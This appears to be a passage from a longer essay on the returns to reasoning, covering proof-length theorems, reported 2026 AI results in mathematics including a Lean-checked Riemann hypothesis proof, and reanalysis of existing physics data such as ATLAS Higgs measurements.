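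In *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Buss (2021) argues against Gödel's optimism from two premises. The first is that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together. The second is that some of this difficulty lies in determining whether a statement has a proof of moderate length. Buss concludes that no machine can answer such questions reliably and quickly. The argument is valid, but the first premise is very close to the conclusion. The evidence for that premise is that people and computers have found mathematics difficult with the methods used so far.

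### Stronger systems and shorter proofs

The cost of a search also depends on how long the shortest proof is, and that depends on the axioms. In a short paper in 1936, Gödel stated what logicians now call the *speed-up theorem*. Let $L_S(\phi)$ be the length of the shortest proof of $\phi$ in the system $S$. If $T$ is one of the systems Gödel considered and $T'$ is the next stronger one, then for every computable function $f$ there is a statement $\phi$, with a proof in both, such that

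$$L_T(\phi)>f\big(L_{T'}(\phi)\big).$$

The function can be $2^n$ or a tower of $n$ twos, and some proof still shrinks by more.

Gödel published no proof of this. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for length measured in steps, as Gödel measured it. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski had published a more general theorem for length in symbols in 1971, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof of their theorem.

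Suppose that $T$ cannot prove some statement $\alpha$, and add $\alpha$ to it as an axiom. If length is counted in symbols, no computable function limits how much longer the shortest proof in $T$ can be than the shortest proof in the stronger system. Suppose such a function existed. For any statement $\sigma$, the stronger system proves "$\alpha$ or $\sigma$" almost at once, so we could find out whether $T$ proves it too by checking every possible proof up to the limit. But $T$ proves "$\alpha$ or $\sigma$" exactly when $T$ with the extra axiom "not $\alpha$" proves $\sigma$. We would therefore have an algorithm that decides what this last system can prove. No such algorithm exists for a consistent system with enough arithmetic, for much the same reason that none solves the halting problem.

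An explicit example is "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) of fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros. PA can prove this statement by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols, but if PA is consistent, any proof in PA has at least a googolplex symbols. With the added axiom that PA is consistent, the proof takes about a page. A reasoner that uses only PA can never write the proof down, however intelligent it is.

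A richer system does not always make proofs much shorter, though. According to *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, Caldon and Ignjatović found in 2005 that adding a stronger form of induction to a very basic arithmetic shortened some proofs more than exponentially. Adding further axioms about sets of numbers then made little difference.

### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos found an example in 1987 that does not refer to its own proof. It has five premises, three of which define a function of two whole numbers:

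$$f(x,1)=2,\quad f(1,y+1)=f(1,y)+2,\quad f(x+1,y+1)=f(x,f(x+1,y)).$$

This makes $f(1,y)$ equal to $2y$, $f(2,y)$ equal to $2^y$, and $f(3,y)$ a tower of $y$ twos. For example, $f(3,4)$ is 65,536, and $f(4,4)$ is a tower of 65,536 twos. The other premises are that 1 has a property $D$ and that whenever a number has $D$, so does the next number. The conclusion is that $f(5,5)$ has $D$.

This is obviously true, but the direct proof reaches $f(5,5)$ one number at a time. Boolos showed that in ordinary logic without lemmas the number of steps is comparable to $f(5,5)$, so nobody could write the proof down in this universe (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022, *Who Finds the Short Proof?*).

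He also found a short proof in a richer logic that allows statements about all properties. In this proof, a number is *reachable* if it has every property that belongs to 1 and passes from each number to the next. One can prove in a few steps that applying $f$ to reachable numbers gives a reachable number, so $f(5,5)$ is reachable. Since $D$ is one of those properties, $f(5,5)$ has it.

Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to several programs that search for proofs in this richer logic. None could solve it unaided. Once the researchers supplied the key definition, the programs found the lemmas themselves, the best in a few milliseconds. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) reports that such programs still do not generally come up with the definition. But they search by fixed rules, and the experiment did not include language models, which might suggest a definition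 or reproduce Boolos's. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much one definition can help than of what machines can't do.

### Definitions and lemmas as compression

The same can happen with less exotic statements. Anyone who can count sees that 51 pigeons won't fit into 50 holes with one pigeon in each. A proof of this by *resolution*, a simple rule that many automatic provers use, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes. *Frege systems* allow more complicated formulas, which can in effect express counting the pigeons. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008) cites Buss's 1987 result that Frege proofs can be exponentially shorter than resolution proofs.

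Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured how much definitions and lemmas shorten the mathematics in Mathlib, a large library written in Lean. They compare this shortening to writing numbers in digits, which turns a million tally marks into seven symbols. The October 2025 version they used had about 464,000 definitions and results. For each one, they replaced every reference to another item with that item's contents, and repeated this until only Lean's basic terms were left. The longest item expanded to about $10^{104}$ terms. Each additional layer of definitions roughly doubled the expanded length, but the items as written typically stayed between about 50 and 120 words and symbols long, even 300 layers up.

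The figure of $10^{104}$ counts a lemma again each time someone uses it, and nobody has looked for a more direct route, so it is not the length of the shortest proof without definitions. It still shows how much work earlier mathematicians have saved later ones. Part of what people call insight is compression of this kind, since the right concept can reduce a long proof to a few steps. A reasoner who knew all of Mathlib would have shortcuts that a specialist in one area lacks, and one who could invent better concepts would have even more.

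### Worst cases and the problems people work on

Even complete systems can be hard to use. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed how slow any algorithm that decides the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone must be. For every large enough $n$, some statement of $n$ symbols takes more than

$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps, where $c$ is a positive constant. If $c$ were 0.1, and 100 symbols were long enough, some statement of 100 symbols would take more than $10^{308}$ steps. Rabin suggested that short statements would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impossible to settle in practice.

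Dean and Naibo (2024) updated this argument in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*. They treat settling open questions, one of the main goals of mathematics, as the general problem of deciding whether any given statement has a proof. That problem is undecidable for strong systems and usually intractable for weak ones, so they conclude that AI will not make settling open questions substantially easier.

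But Fischer and Rabin proved only that some statements of each length are this hard, not that most are. Worst-case difficulty also applies only to a set of questions. For any single true-or-false question, one of two trivial programs, "print true" or "print false", gives the right answer, and the difficulty is in knowing which. The same theorems apply to human mathematicians, who have still proved a great many results, so the theorems don't imply that human ability is close to the limit.

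Dean and Naibo take seriously one form of this objection, that the questions mathematicians choose may be easier or harder than the general case. They compare it with testing for primes, where numbers of the form $2^m-1$ have long had their own quick test. To support their position, they noted that computers had not yet resolved any famous open question. The successes they examined came from what they regard as refined brute-force search. That evidence has dated quickly, since the Riemann hypothesis, which is on their list of famous questions, now has an announced proof in Lean.

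Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, describes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's plan to find out why people can feasibly find proofs of the statements that interest them. One likely reason is that mathematicians prefer questions that seem within reach of known ideas. Aksenov and colleagues suggest another reason, that human mathematics is confined to the small region where definitions compress well. Both would make typical research problems easier than the worst case. But famous open problems have also been selected for difficulty, because the easier ones have already been solved.

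If a finite search would settle a question, the size of the search sets an upper limit on the computation needed, and reasoning can reduce that computation enormously. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some solution of $a^2+b^2=c^2$ has all three numbers the same colour. There are about $10^{2355}$ possible colourings, but the researchers reduced the problem to just under a trillion cases. A computer then produced a 200-terabyte proof, and nobody knows whether a short one exists.

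No such limit is known for most famous conjectures. No computable formula can give an upper limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof from the statement's length, because one could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching up to that limit, and no algorithm can do that. Aksenov and colleagues mention that the shortest proof of Goldbach's conjecture might be $10^{100}$ lines long. If so, no reasoner could write it out, and proving the conjecture would require a stronger axiom that allowed a shorter proof.

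## What the mathematical results of 2026 show about returns to reasoning

Pure mathematics is a good place to measure returns to intelligence, because nobody has to wait for an experiment. The axioms stay the same and anyone can read the literature. If a new reasoner solves a problem that no one else could solve, it either had a better idea or used more computing time, and it is hard to tell which.

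### Olympiad scores and later research

The best evidence about people comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers attempt six problems worth seven points each every year. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), followed 4,711 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their later papers and citations in mathematics. Each extra point scored was associated with 2.6 percent more papers and 4.5 percent more citations. If those percentages compound, someone who scored 40 would have about 1.7 times as many papers and about 2.4 times as many citations as someone who scored 20. These are large differences within a group of people who were all among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

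Ability doesn't explain the whole difference. High scorers were also more likely to stay in mathematics, so the comparison is partly between mathematicians and people who left the field. Opportunity matters too, since contestants from low-income countries published about a third less than contestants from rich countries with equally high scores. A count of papers also doesn't show whether stronger mathematicians solved problems that weaker ones never could have, or just solved similar problems faster.

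### From ten test problems to Navier-Stokes

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians gave AI developers a week to solve ten unpublished, research-level problems from the mathematicians' own work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the challenge, which was called First Proof. OpenAI solved five of the problems, according to Harvey's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (2026). Its models received feedback from human experts, although the rules prohibited mathematical help from people.

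On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among $n$ points can't grow much faster than $n$. A row of $n$ points, each one unit from the next, has $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid has nearly $2n$. Understanding AI calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

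The ten advances of that title followed around the start of August and came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes a statement from OpenAI that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated the arguments into Lean.

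The next result was far more expensive. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. This is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI announced a solution, written entirely in Lean, on 8 September, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The company reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Awan's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (2026) says the agents reached the solution in 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, their combined running time was about a century.

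The agents had earlier work to draw on. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about progress he had made on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The two were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close, and Buckmaster says its agents followed the same route he and Alpöge had. ETV Bharat also reports accusations that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools. OpenAI strongly denies the accusations.

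The dispute affects how much we can learn about reasoning from the result. If Buckmaster is right about the route, people had already come up with much of the good idea, and the agents' achievement was to finish in days what might have taken two experts, who were also using AI, weeks or months.

### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results but doesn't explain the difference. A family can include several proofs of the same result, so there may be fewer results than manuscripts.

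The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but the company withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he would treat any claim that a single agent solved problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

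The proofs vary in how well they have been checked. Many have Lean versions, but many don't, and OpenAI warned that some of those without one could contain mistakes. The papers include claimed results on famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. By late November, experts had found some papers impressive and others wrong or unreadable, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article.

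The most important claim was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the *zeta function*, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely tied to the prime numbers. Apart from some trivial ones, its zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly 1/2. If no zero has a real part above $\theta$, the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, stays close to a smooth estimate $\mathrm{Li}(x)$:

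$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\le C\,x^{\theta}\ln x,$$

for some constant $C$. Before October nobody had excluded zeros with real parts as close to 1 as one likes. OpenAI's *quasi-Riemann* result excludes everything above 7/8. There are about $10^{38}$ primes up to $10^{40}$. Leaving aside the constant and the logarithm, a limit of 7/8 keeps the error to about $10^{35}$, and the full hypothesis keeps it to about $10^{20}$. This result was an exception to OpenAI's fixed procedure, and people edited the write-up to make it readable.

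### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, with a four-page note about how he and Anthropic's model Claude had found it. He traces the argument back to Stepanov's method for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which is about counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. The method uses a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over, as $x^3$ is three times zero at $x=0$. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros counted in this way. If it vanishes $m$ times at each of $N$ solutions, then

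$$N\le \frac{d}{m}.$$

A polynomial of degree 1,000 that vanishes 10 times at each solution allows at most 100 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times. Alpöge compares the problem to differentiating a whole number.

One of OpenAI's October proofs looked to Alpöge like Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. By his account, he saw how two ideas might combine in a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to a similar setting for the real one. Claude then proposed replacing the repeated zeros with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, the chain has about $\sqrt X$ links, or 1,000 when $X$ is a million. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he has little mastery of one of the fields the proof relies on. His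 timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean with no written explanation. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The two organisations behind the software, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the declaration. Experts had already vetted the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matches it exactly. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to turn up in another.

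In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked the proof himself at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists as propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. Roughly, these allow one to treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and treat equivalent objects as the same. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, but number theorists rarely need the extra strength. Some mathematicians had wondered whether the hypothesis was independent of the usual axioms, and they now know that proving it didn't require new ones.

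The proof also covers a generalised Riemann hypothesis for *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it does not cover the wider families of functions that people often include under the same name.

According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and said that a 250,000-page written version he had mentioned was a joke. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The short version passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, is designed primarily for readability.

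The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

### Results since then

Anthropic has since published a claimed proof, by Claude, of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is $ad-bc$, and changing the minus sign to a plus gives the *permanent*, $ad+bc$. For a 13-by-13 table, both are sums of more than six billion products. A method taught to students computes the determinant with under a thousand multiplications and divisions, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent. In a 70-page paper, Claude claims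 to prove that any method using only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. If the proof is correct, it is an example of reasoning that establishes a limit on what any later reasoner can do.

Lean accepts the proof, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician has checked it. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean states what the paper claims. This was much easier for the Riemann hypothesis because its definition was already in the library.

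In early December, researchers at Google and the University of Illinois announced a proof of the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture. This case states that any convex solid can be covered by eight smaller copies of itself. A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can contain two of its corners. The AI model Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof with little human involvement, according to Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026), and another system based on the same model translated it into Lean.

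### What forecasters expected

Very few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2026. Terence Tao, whom many regard as the leading living mathematician, said 35 days beforehand that it needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050 as a date. *Superforecasters*, people who have done very well in forecasting contests, gave a 10 percent probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the announcement. Asked about a 40-day window, Claude gave a probability of 0.05 percent. thezvi collected most of these predictions and noted that many Metaculus users rarely update theirs.

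A single surprise should change one's mind only by a limited amount. The superforecasters gave the actual outcome one-fifth of the probability that a 50 percent forecast would have given it, which is a likelihood ratio of 5. Claude's answer did much worse, but it covered a shorter period.

The errors are more useful as evidence of how well experts can tell what a problem lacks. Anthropic said in August that it was working on the hypothesis but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Tao told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prized the problem because they were pretty sure it needed either new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He seems to have been right about what it needed but wrong about how long it would take. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people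 built. If she is right, much of what the proof needed was already in the literature, but nobody had put it together.

### Unreported failures and easy targets

In *Two critical updates re*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in August that OpenAI had published its ten successes without listing the problems it had tried and failed to solve. He called this "a numerator without a denominator". A system that solves ten of 10,000 problems is much weaker than one that solves ten of twelve.

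The October release provided a partial answer. If each of the 372 families settles one of the roughly 4,000 problems, the success rate was about 9 percent. This figure is rough because some families may cover several problems and others report partial progress. OpenAI also chose the problems. Even so, solving one in eleven long-standing problems at three hours each is remarkable, though most remained unsolved.

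Marcus suspected that the solved problems suited a particular kind of search and checking. His evidence was that Alpöge had reproduced about half of the August results within 24 hours, using a Claude model that was already public. Perhaps the hard part was finding out which problems could be solved this way. That is plausible for the August results, although someone who repeats a discovery has the advantage of knowing there is something to find.

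The Riemann hypothesis is much less likely to have been singled out afterwards because it turned out to be easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that people had named it for decades beforehand as the sign of a dangerously capable AI. The Clay list is a good denominator for a success rate for the same reason, since the institute fixed it in 2000. Six of its seven problems were open when 2026 began, and by December two of those had proofs in Lean. AI companies have presumably tried the other four as well, including P versus NP, but all four remain unsolved.

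### Solving problems and building theories

In a lecture on 26 July, Tao distinguished solving open problems from building theory, which means finding the definitions and questions that organise a subject. Marcus wrote in August that there was no evidence AI could build theory. According to Nakanune.ru, the Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov made a similar point after the latest results, saying that AI has so far solved only problems that people posed.

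This objection is correct to date, since every problem in this section came from a person. But the division of labour was less clear within the Riemann proof. In June Tao had imagined people "claiming the creative parts" while AI did most of the technical work, in the words of an article quoted by Willison (2026). Alpöge's account only partly fits that description. He chose the direction, but he credits Claude with both the technical work and the surprising step, the chain of theta lifts. Whether that chain becomes part of a theory will depend on whether others can use it elsewhere.

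Mathematicians will have to understand the proof to use it. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Rubinstein's 265-page explanation, which he is writing with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements and proves none of them outright. According to Vedomosti, one of the October proofs simplified the work of a postdoctoral researcher in London, who still didn't know whether anybody understood that proof. In September, several Fields medallists had warned that the companies' race to solve problems was harming mathematics by disrupting the way mathematicians pass on ideas.

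Some evidence suggests that understanding lags behind proof by weeks rather than decades. OpenAI's October release also claimed to rule out *Landau-Siegel zeros*, hypothetical zeros of certain L-functions very close to 1. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that mathematicians posted a series of simpler proofs within a month. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version by talking to Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, was aiming for more elementary methods, which shortened the proof to three pages. AI is therefore speeding up explanations as well, at least for a result of this size. The Riemann proof is far longer and may take much more work to explain.

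### What people might have done without AI

Measuring returns also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. He says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems, according to thezvi.

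AI may have saved decades if the draft can't be repaired, but perhaps only a few years if it can, because people were then already close to a proof. Long proofs with known gaps often fail, so the draft is weak evidence that people were close. Marcus du Sautoy, a British mathematician, thinks his own case is clearer. AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and he says he would probably have died without learning the answer.

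Jonathan Keating of Oxford never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann result in his lifetime, and he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. But Alpöge reached the full proof only 41 days after OpenAI published the October results, and he says that one of them gave him a crucial hint. The advance may have been two smaller steps, each of which made the other more valuable, rather than one enormous step.

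### Better reasoning or more computing

Suppose that $S(r,c)$ is the share of a fixed list of problems that a reasoner $r$ solves with an amount of computing $c$. The return to better reasoning is

$$S(r',c)-S(r,c),$$

where $r'$ is the better reasoner, and the return to more computing is $S(r,c')-S(r,c)$ for a larger amount $c'$. The announcements of 2026 changed the model, the budget and the list of problems all at once.

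| Result | Reported effort | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results (August) | About $2,000 for all ten | Attempts on other problems, writing up and Lean |
| Navier-Stokes (September) | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Earlier human work on the route |
| October release | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Computing time for individual problems |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | One mathematician and Claude for 41 days | How much computing Claude used |

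The small budgets are the best evidence that better reasoning produced these results. Universities could have spent two thousand dollars on computing at any time in the past few decades, but the programs they had would not have found these proofs. Speed alone is also an unlikely explanation, because making a blind search a million times faster adds only a few steps to the proofs it can reach.

More agents can still make a great difference once a model is good enough. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

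$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, it is practically certain that at least one will succeed. If each agent's chance is one in a billion, the whole swarm succeeds about once in 100,000 tries, and it would take a million times as many agents to match the first case. A better model could close the gap without extra agents. Real agents share training and therefore blind spots, so their attempts aren't independent and a swarm helps less than these figures suggest. The method also needs an efficient way to recognise a successful attempt, which Lean provides.

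The Navier-Stokes swarm probably belongs to this middle range, where the model had some chance of success and more computing raised it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts the swarm with the single agents used in October. This suggests that OpenAI needed far less computing per result a month later, but the October problems may have been easier, and only OpenAI knows how the runs went. Lean can verify a proof, but it can't show how much searching or human help went into finding it.

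The gain from a better model is not a return to computing in the sense used here, even though companies train models on enormous numbers of processors. Training changes the reasoner, which then solves more problems with the same computing budget. The computing used in training still matters to anyone who wants to know what progress costs.

None of these announcements measures $S$ directly. Measuring it would require a fixed list of problems chosen by outsiders, as the ten First Proof questions were, and a full count of failures. Researchers could then measure the return to better reasoning by running later models on the same list with the same budget, and the return to computing by running the same model with ten times the budget.

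## Searching for new physics in data already recorded

The mathematical results of 2026 needed no new measurements. The nearest equivalent in physics is *reanalysis*, a new analysis of existing measurements, often ones recorded for another purpose. It is cheap compared with building a machine, and if old records contain unnoticed effects, a better reasoner could start finding them immediately. How much it would find depends on what data the experimenters kept and how much of the evidence in them earlier analysts used.

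### What the Large Hadron Collider keeps

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, makes bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second. Its two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, cannot store the data from every crossing, so each has a *trigger*, a system that decides within a fraction of a second which crossings to record.

Toffolin (2026), in *The ATLAS Trigger System*, describes how ATLAS did this in the run from 2022 to 2026. Custom electronics coarsely checked every crossing and passed on about 100,000 a second. About 60,000 processor cores then analyzed these crossings in more detail, typically for 300 milliseconds each, and kept about 3,000 a second. CERN's *The CMS Trigger System for Run 3* gives similar figures for CMS, with up to 110,000 a second after the first stage and about 2,600 after the second.

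ATLAS therefore kept a full record of about one crossing in 13,000. A full record takes up 1.5 megabytes, so keeping one for every crossing would have meant writing 60 terabytes a second.

Most of the collisions that the trigger discarded were of kinds that physicists had already seen in enormous numbers. But its designers could only write selection rules for what they thought of. ATLAS uses about 1,500 of these rules, according to CERN, and an unforeseen process might satisfy none of them. If such a process happened 1,000 times and ATLAS kept those crossings no more often than average, the expected number in storage would be less than 0.1. The stored data would then probably contain no example of the process, so no later reasoner could find it there, however intelligent.

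ATLAS has kept data on more collisions by also saving stripped-down records of 4.5 kilobytes, at up to 6,000 a second in 2022. More than 300 of these fit in the space of one full record. CERN Courier reports that after a planned upgrade, the first stage will pass on a million crossings a second in ATLAS and 760,000 in CMS. ATLAS will then store about 10,000 a second, which is still only one in 4,000 crossings. Better reasoning could help a great deal with triggers, but only for collisions that haven't happened yet.

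### Overlooked evidence in archives

In October 1917 astronomers at Mount Wilson Observatory in California photographed the spectrum of a faint star that Adriaan van Maanen had recently discovered. The plate shows calcium at the star's surface. The star is a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of an ordinary star, and its gravity is so strong that heavy elements sink below the surface within a few million years. The calcium must therefore have arrived fairly recently, and it came from rocky debris that fell onto the star. Jay Farihi of University College London asked to see the plate while writing a review, and in 2016 he pointed out that it was the oldest known evidence of planetary material around another star.

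Andrew McKellar took a temperature in 1941 without knowing what he was measuring. Molecules of cyanogen in interstellar gas can be at rest or slowly rotating, and at temperature $T$ (in kelvin) the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{n_1}{n_0}=3e^{-5.45/T}.$$

Without any warmth, none of the cyanogen molecules would rotate. McKellar found enough of them rotating to imply a temperature of about 2.3 kelvin. A standard 1950 textbook said this figure had only a very restricted meaning. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson announced a faint radio glow from every direction, left over from the early universe. Astronomers soon realised that this radiation, now known to have a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, had been warming the cyanogen. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted such radiation, at about 5 kelvin, in 1948, so the prediction and the measurement were both in print for 17 years before anyone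 connected them.

Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, called this sort of thing "undiscovered public knowledge". In 1986 he noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea for some patients.

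The first fast radio burst was overlooked simply because it did not repeat and the search that recorded it was for pulsars, which are stars that emit regular pulses. The Parkes telescope in Australia recorded the burst in August 2001, and it lasted less than 5 milliseconds. Duncan Lorimer and his colleagues found it in 2007, when they searched the archive for single pulses.

In the 1917 and 1941 cases, the measurement was available, but the right hypothesis either didn't exist or hadn't been applied to it. In the 2001 case, nobody had run the right search. All three show that better reasoning can achieve a lot with existing data, but they also relied heavily on new observations. Astronomers doubted Lorimer's burst for years, partly because the same telescope picked up similar-looking signals that turned out to come from microwave ovens. Four more bursts in 2013 did the most to convince them.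 These cases are also remembered because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the archives that people searched without finding anything.

### A better analysis of the same collisions

Particle physicists can sometimes measure how much an earlier analysis missed. They state the strength of evidence in *standard deviations*, written σ. If there is nothing to find, chance produces an excess of at least 3σ about once in 740 tries and one of at least 5σ about once in 3.5 million. Physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

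ATLAS gained a lot by applying a method called *neural simulation-based inference* to the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles mass. A Higgs boson normally has a mass of 125 GeV, about 133 times that of a proton, but quantum theory allows it to exist very briefly with a much larger mass. ATLAS looked for these heavy versions in collisions that produced four electrons or muons. The same four particles can also appear without a Higgs boson, and the two processes interfere like waves, so in some parts of the data the Higgs boson makes these collisions rarer instead of more common.

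An earlier ATLAS analysis sorted the collisions into the bins of a histogram and treated all those in a bin as identical, which loses information in much the same way as the gambler's assistant who recorded only which side of the coin came up more often. *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (2024), by the ATLAS Collaboration, estimates a likelihood ratio for each collision separately:

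1. Simulate collisions for every process that can produce the four particles, including the detector's response.
2. Describe each collision by 14 measured quantities, such as the combined mass of the four particles.
3. For each process $X$, train neural networks to tell its simulated collisions from those of a fixed reference mixture. If both are equally common in training, an ideal network gives a collision $x$ the score
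$$s(x)=\frac{p_X(x)}{p_X(x)+p_{\text{ref}}(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_X(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}=\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}.$$
A score of 0.8 means that the collision is four times as probable under $X$ as under the reference.
4. Combine these ratios, weighting each process by how often it should occur if the Higgs signal has strength $\mu$. A strength of 0 means no signal, and 1 is the Standard Model's prediction.
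5. Add up the logarithms of the combined ratios for the real collisions, along with terms for the number of collisions and for the uncertainties in the simulation, and find the $\mu$ that fits best.
6. Repeat the analysis on many simulated data sets with a known $\mu$ to see how often chance produces a result as strong.

The steps use the same probability theory as the broken milk jug example, but neural networks estimate the ratios that nobody can calculate by hand. ATLAS reused the collisions and selection rules from the earlier analysis. The expected significance, meaning the result a typical data set would give if the Standard Model is right, rose from 0.5σ to 1.3σ. Significance usually grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a similar gain from more data alone would have taken about seven times as many collisions, though interference makes this estimate rough.

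The significance ATLAS observed rose from 0.8σ to 2.5σ, partly by luck. If the Standard Model is right, evidence at least that strong would appear about 11 percent of the time. The best-fit signal strength was 0.87, with an uncertainty of more than 0.5, so the better method mostly confirmed the existing theory.

### Galaxy maps and gravitational waves

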